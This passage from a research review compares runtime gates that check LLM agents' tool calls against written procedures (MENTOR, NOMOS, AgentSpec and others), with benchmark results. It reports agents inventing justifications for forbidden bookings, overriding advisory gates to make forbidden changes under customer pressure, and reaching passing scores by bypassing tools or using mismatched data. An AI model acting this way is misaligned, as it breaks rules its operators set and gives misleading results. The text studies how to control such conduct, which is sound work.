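*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own route but checks every tool call before it runs. In its example, a company's travel manual requires staff to check the distance before booking, bans flights of less than 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if staff have an urgent reason and there is no economy seat. Without the checks, agents often invented an urgent reason.

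A language model translates the manual into logical rules once, and the system then uses them for every task. For a trip from x to y, two of the rules look roughly like this:

```
not book(x, y)   W   check_distance(x, y)
F booked(x, y)
```

W means that the first part must hold until the second happens, or forever if it never does. So the agent can't book a route before checking that route's distance, and checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't allow it to book Toronto to Montreal. F means "eventually", so the agent must make a successful booking before it finishes. This second rule is needed because an agent could satisfy the first by doing nothing.

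If the agent tries to book too early, MENTOR blocks the call, shows it the rule and suggests checking the distance. It also stops the agent from finishing while it still has a duty to carry out, unless the agent reaches the call limit.

The suggestions are important because an agent that only gets refusals may never finish its task. AgentSpec, which blocks calls without suggesting others, stopped a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but five runs ended with no flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call, refused 50 calls in a row from one agent because the model had misread the manual.

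MENTOR made agents more consistent. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five attempts on 61 per cent of airline tasks with MENTOR and 34 per cent without it. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate on the same tasks stayed at 67 per cent, but the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 55 to 64 per cent. With only 44 tasks, that rise may be due to chance.

Those tasks come from a benchmark that the same researchers built using logic similar to MENTOR's, which may favour their system. But MENTOR also did well on another group's banking tasks, where it raised the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 completed in all five attempts from zero to 76 per cent. For Qwen3.6, a stronger model, the share rose only from 82 to 90 per cent.

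MENTOR also checks the inputs to each call, which exposed a flaw in SOP-Bench. In the patient registration tasks, the simulated registration tool returns the right answer whatever inputs it receives. Anand and colleagues found that in 68 per cent of the "successful" runs by the small model Qwen3, and 48 per cent of Llama 3.1's, the agent had registered the patient with details that didn't match its own lookups. Schabert and Peters counted only tool names, so their method would have missed this. Patient registration was one of the procedures on which they reported the largest gains.

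MENTOR still needs a language model at run time to turn the request and any free-text results into facts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar gate that needs no language model at run time. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims, so an agent couldn't unlock business class by making up a reason.

### Showing, advising or blocking

Zhang and colleagues compared four levels of control in their simulated projects. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned finished work. At the first level, the agent had only the instructions and the conversation. The second added an accurate checklist of what it had done. At the third, the agent was told whether to carry out the requested step, and the fourth also blocked any action that broke the rules. A project counted as a success only if the agent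 made no mistakes.

| Level of control, ten-step projects | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Direct advice | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Blocking | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Showing the agent an accurate checklist helped surprisingly little. In one example, Qwen3-235B repeated a step after acknowledging that the checklist marked it as done. The weaker models needed blocking most, though reasoning closed much of the gap.

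The 98 per cent is poor evidence of the agent's own reliability, because a simple program that tried to carry out every request scored 99 per cent behind the same gate. The remaining failures were mostly omissions, since the gate can block a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one.

The researchers then tested Qwen3-235B on airline tasks they hadn't designed. The advisory gate blocked a forbidden change once and returned the reason, but allowed the change if the agent repeated the request.

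| Control, 100 runs each | Success | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the written policy | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant rules shown with the data | 52% | 4 |
| Advisory gate | 49% | 8 |
| Blocking gate | 54% | 0 |

All three controls raised the success rate by similar amounts, but only blocking eliminated the forbidden changes. Agents usually overrode the advisory gate under pressure from the simulated customer. One explained that it would "proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture".

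The blocking gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded 73.0 per cent of the time without it and 75.5 per cent with it. The model rarely attempted a forbidden change. Most of its mistakes were wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight, and eligibility rules can't catch those.

Blocking did harm when the gate had to make a judgement. On PM-Bench, agents go through a simulated week and must recognise when each planned task is due. Scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and mistaken actions. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 unaided and 0.72 with a record of its plans, but only 0.55 when a gate blocked any action that the gate's own model classified as not due. The gate blocked about 22 actions per run, although about 17 of those actions were correct. The test covers only one simulated week, but the result supports limiting gates to facts that software can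 check.

### When the procedure is wrong

Written guidance can help an agent avoid practical mistakes. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), failures from the computing environment fell from 5.3 to 0.2 per cent when agents had skills to follow, but the skills didn't automatically fix a wrong algorithm.

An agent that can see the whole procedure may work around a mistake in it, but an agent that receives one step at a time usually can't. In pilot runs of Schabert and Peters' customer service procedure, one-step delivery scored 14 points lower than the full text because the procedure tested whether to escalate a case before testing whether it was already resolved. One-step delivery also made this mistake much easier to find, since it was visible in the step records. Another model used those records to swap the tests in under a minute, and the gap shrank to four points.

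Schabert and Peters left a warehouse procedure out of the main results because one of its tools was faulty. The tool determined whether a barcode matched by checking whether the order number was even, and its results differed from the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 45 per cent when it followed the procedure one step at a time. It scored 57 per cent when given the whole text, because it then bypassed the tool and read the barcode result from the task's data. Schabert and Peters treat the higher score as misleading. In a real warehouse, though, an agent that noticed a faulty scanner would be useful, provided it reported the problem rather than silently avoiding the scanner and leaving the fault in place for everyone else.

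MENTOR would enforce a mistake in the manual, because its translation process checks the rules only against the manual. Translation can also add mistakes. Translating the purchasing procedure from Nakayama and colleagues would require choosing how to treat an expense of exactly $250, and the gate would then apply that choice on every run, even if the manager meant something else.

A gate that relies on wrong facts can be worse than no gate. On one set of tasks, Qwen3 without MENTOR succeeded in all five attempts 33 per cent of the time. With MENTOR and GPT-4.1 supplying the facts, it succeeded in all three attempts 80 per cent of the time. When Llama 3.1 supplied the facts instead, the rate fell to 2 per cent.

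Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted their gate's record of the project and saw a similar collapse. Success fell from 98 to 72 per cent with an average of about one error per project, and to 41 per cent with about two. Most of the damage came from agents obeying wrong advice, for example by skipping a step the gate had wrongly marked as done, so more obedient agents are more vulnerable to a faulty gate.

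The rules also need testing. One automatic translation of the airline policy would have blocked 10 of the 49 changes in the benchmark's own correct solutions. The version in the main test blocked none, but the researchers had refined its rules using such solutions, which most businesses don't have. For rules that fail testing, they suggest using the advisory gate, so that an agent can override a bad rule. But in the airline test, agents overrode good rules eight times. The gate also couldn't refer a disputed refusal to a member of staff, which an airline would probably want when a customer insists that a rule is wrong.
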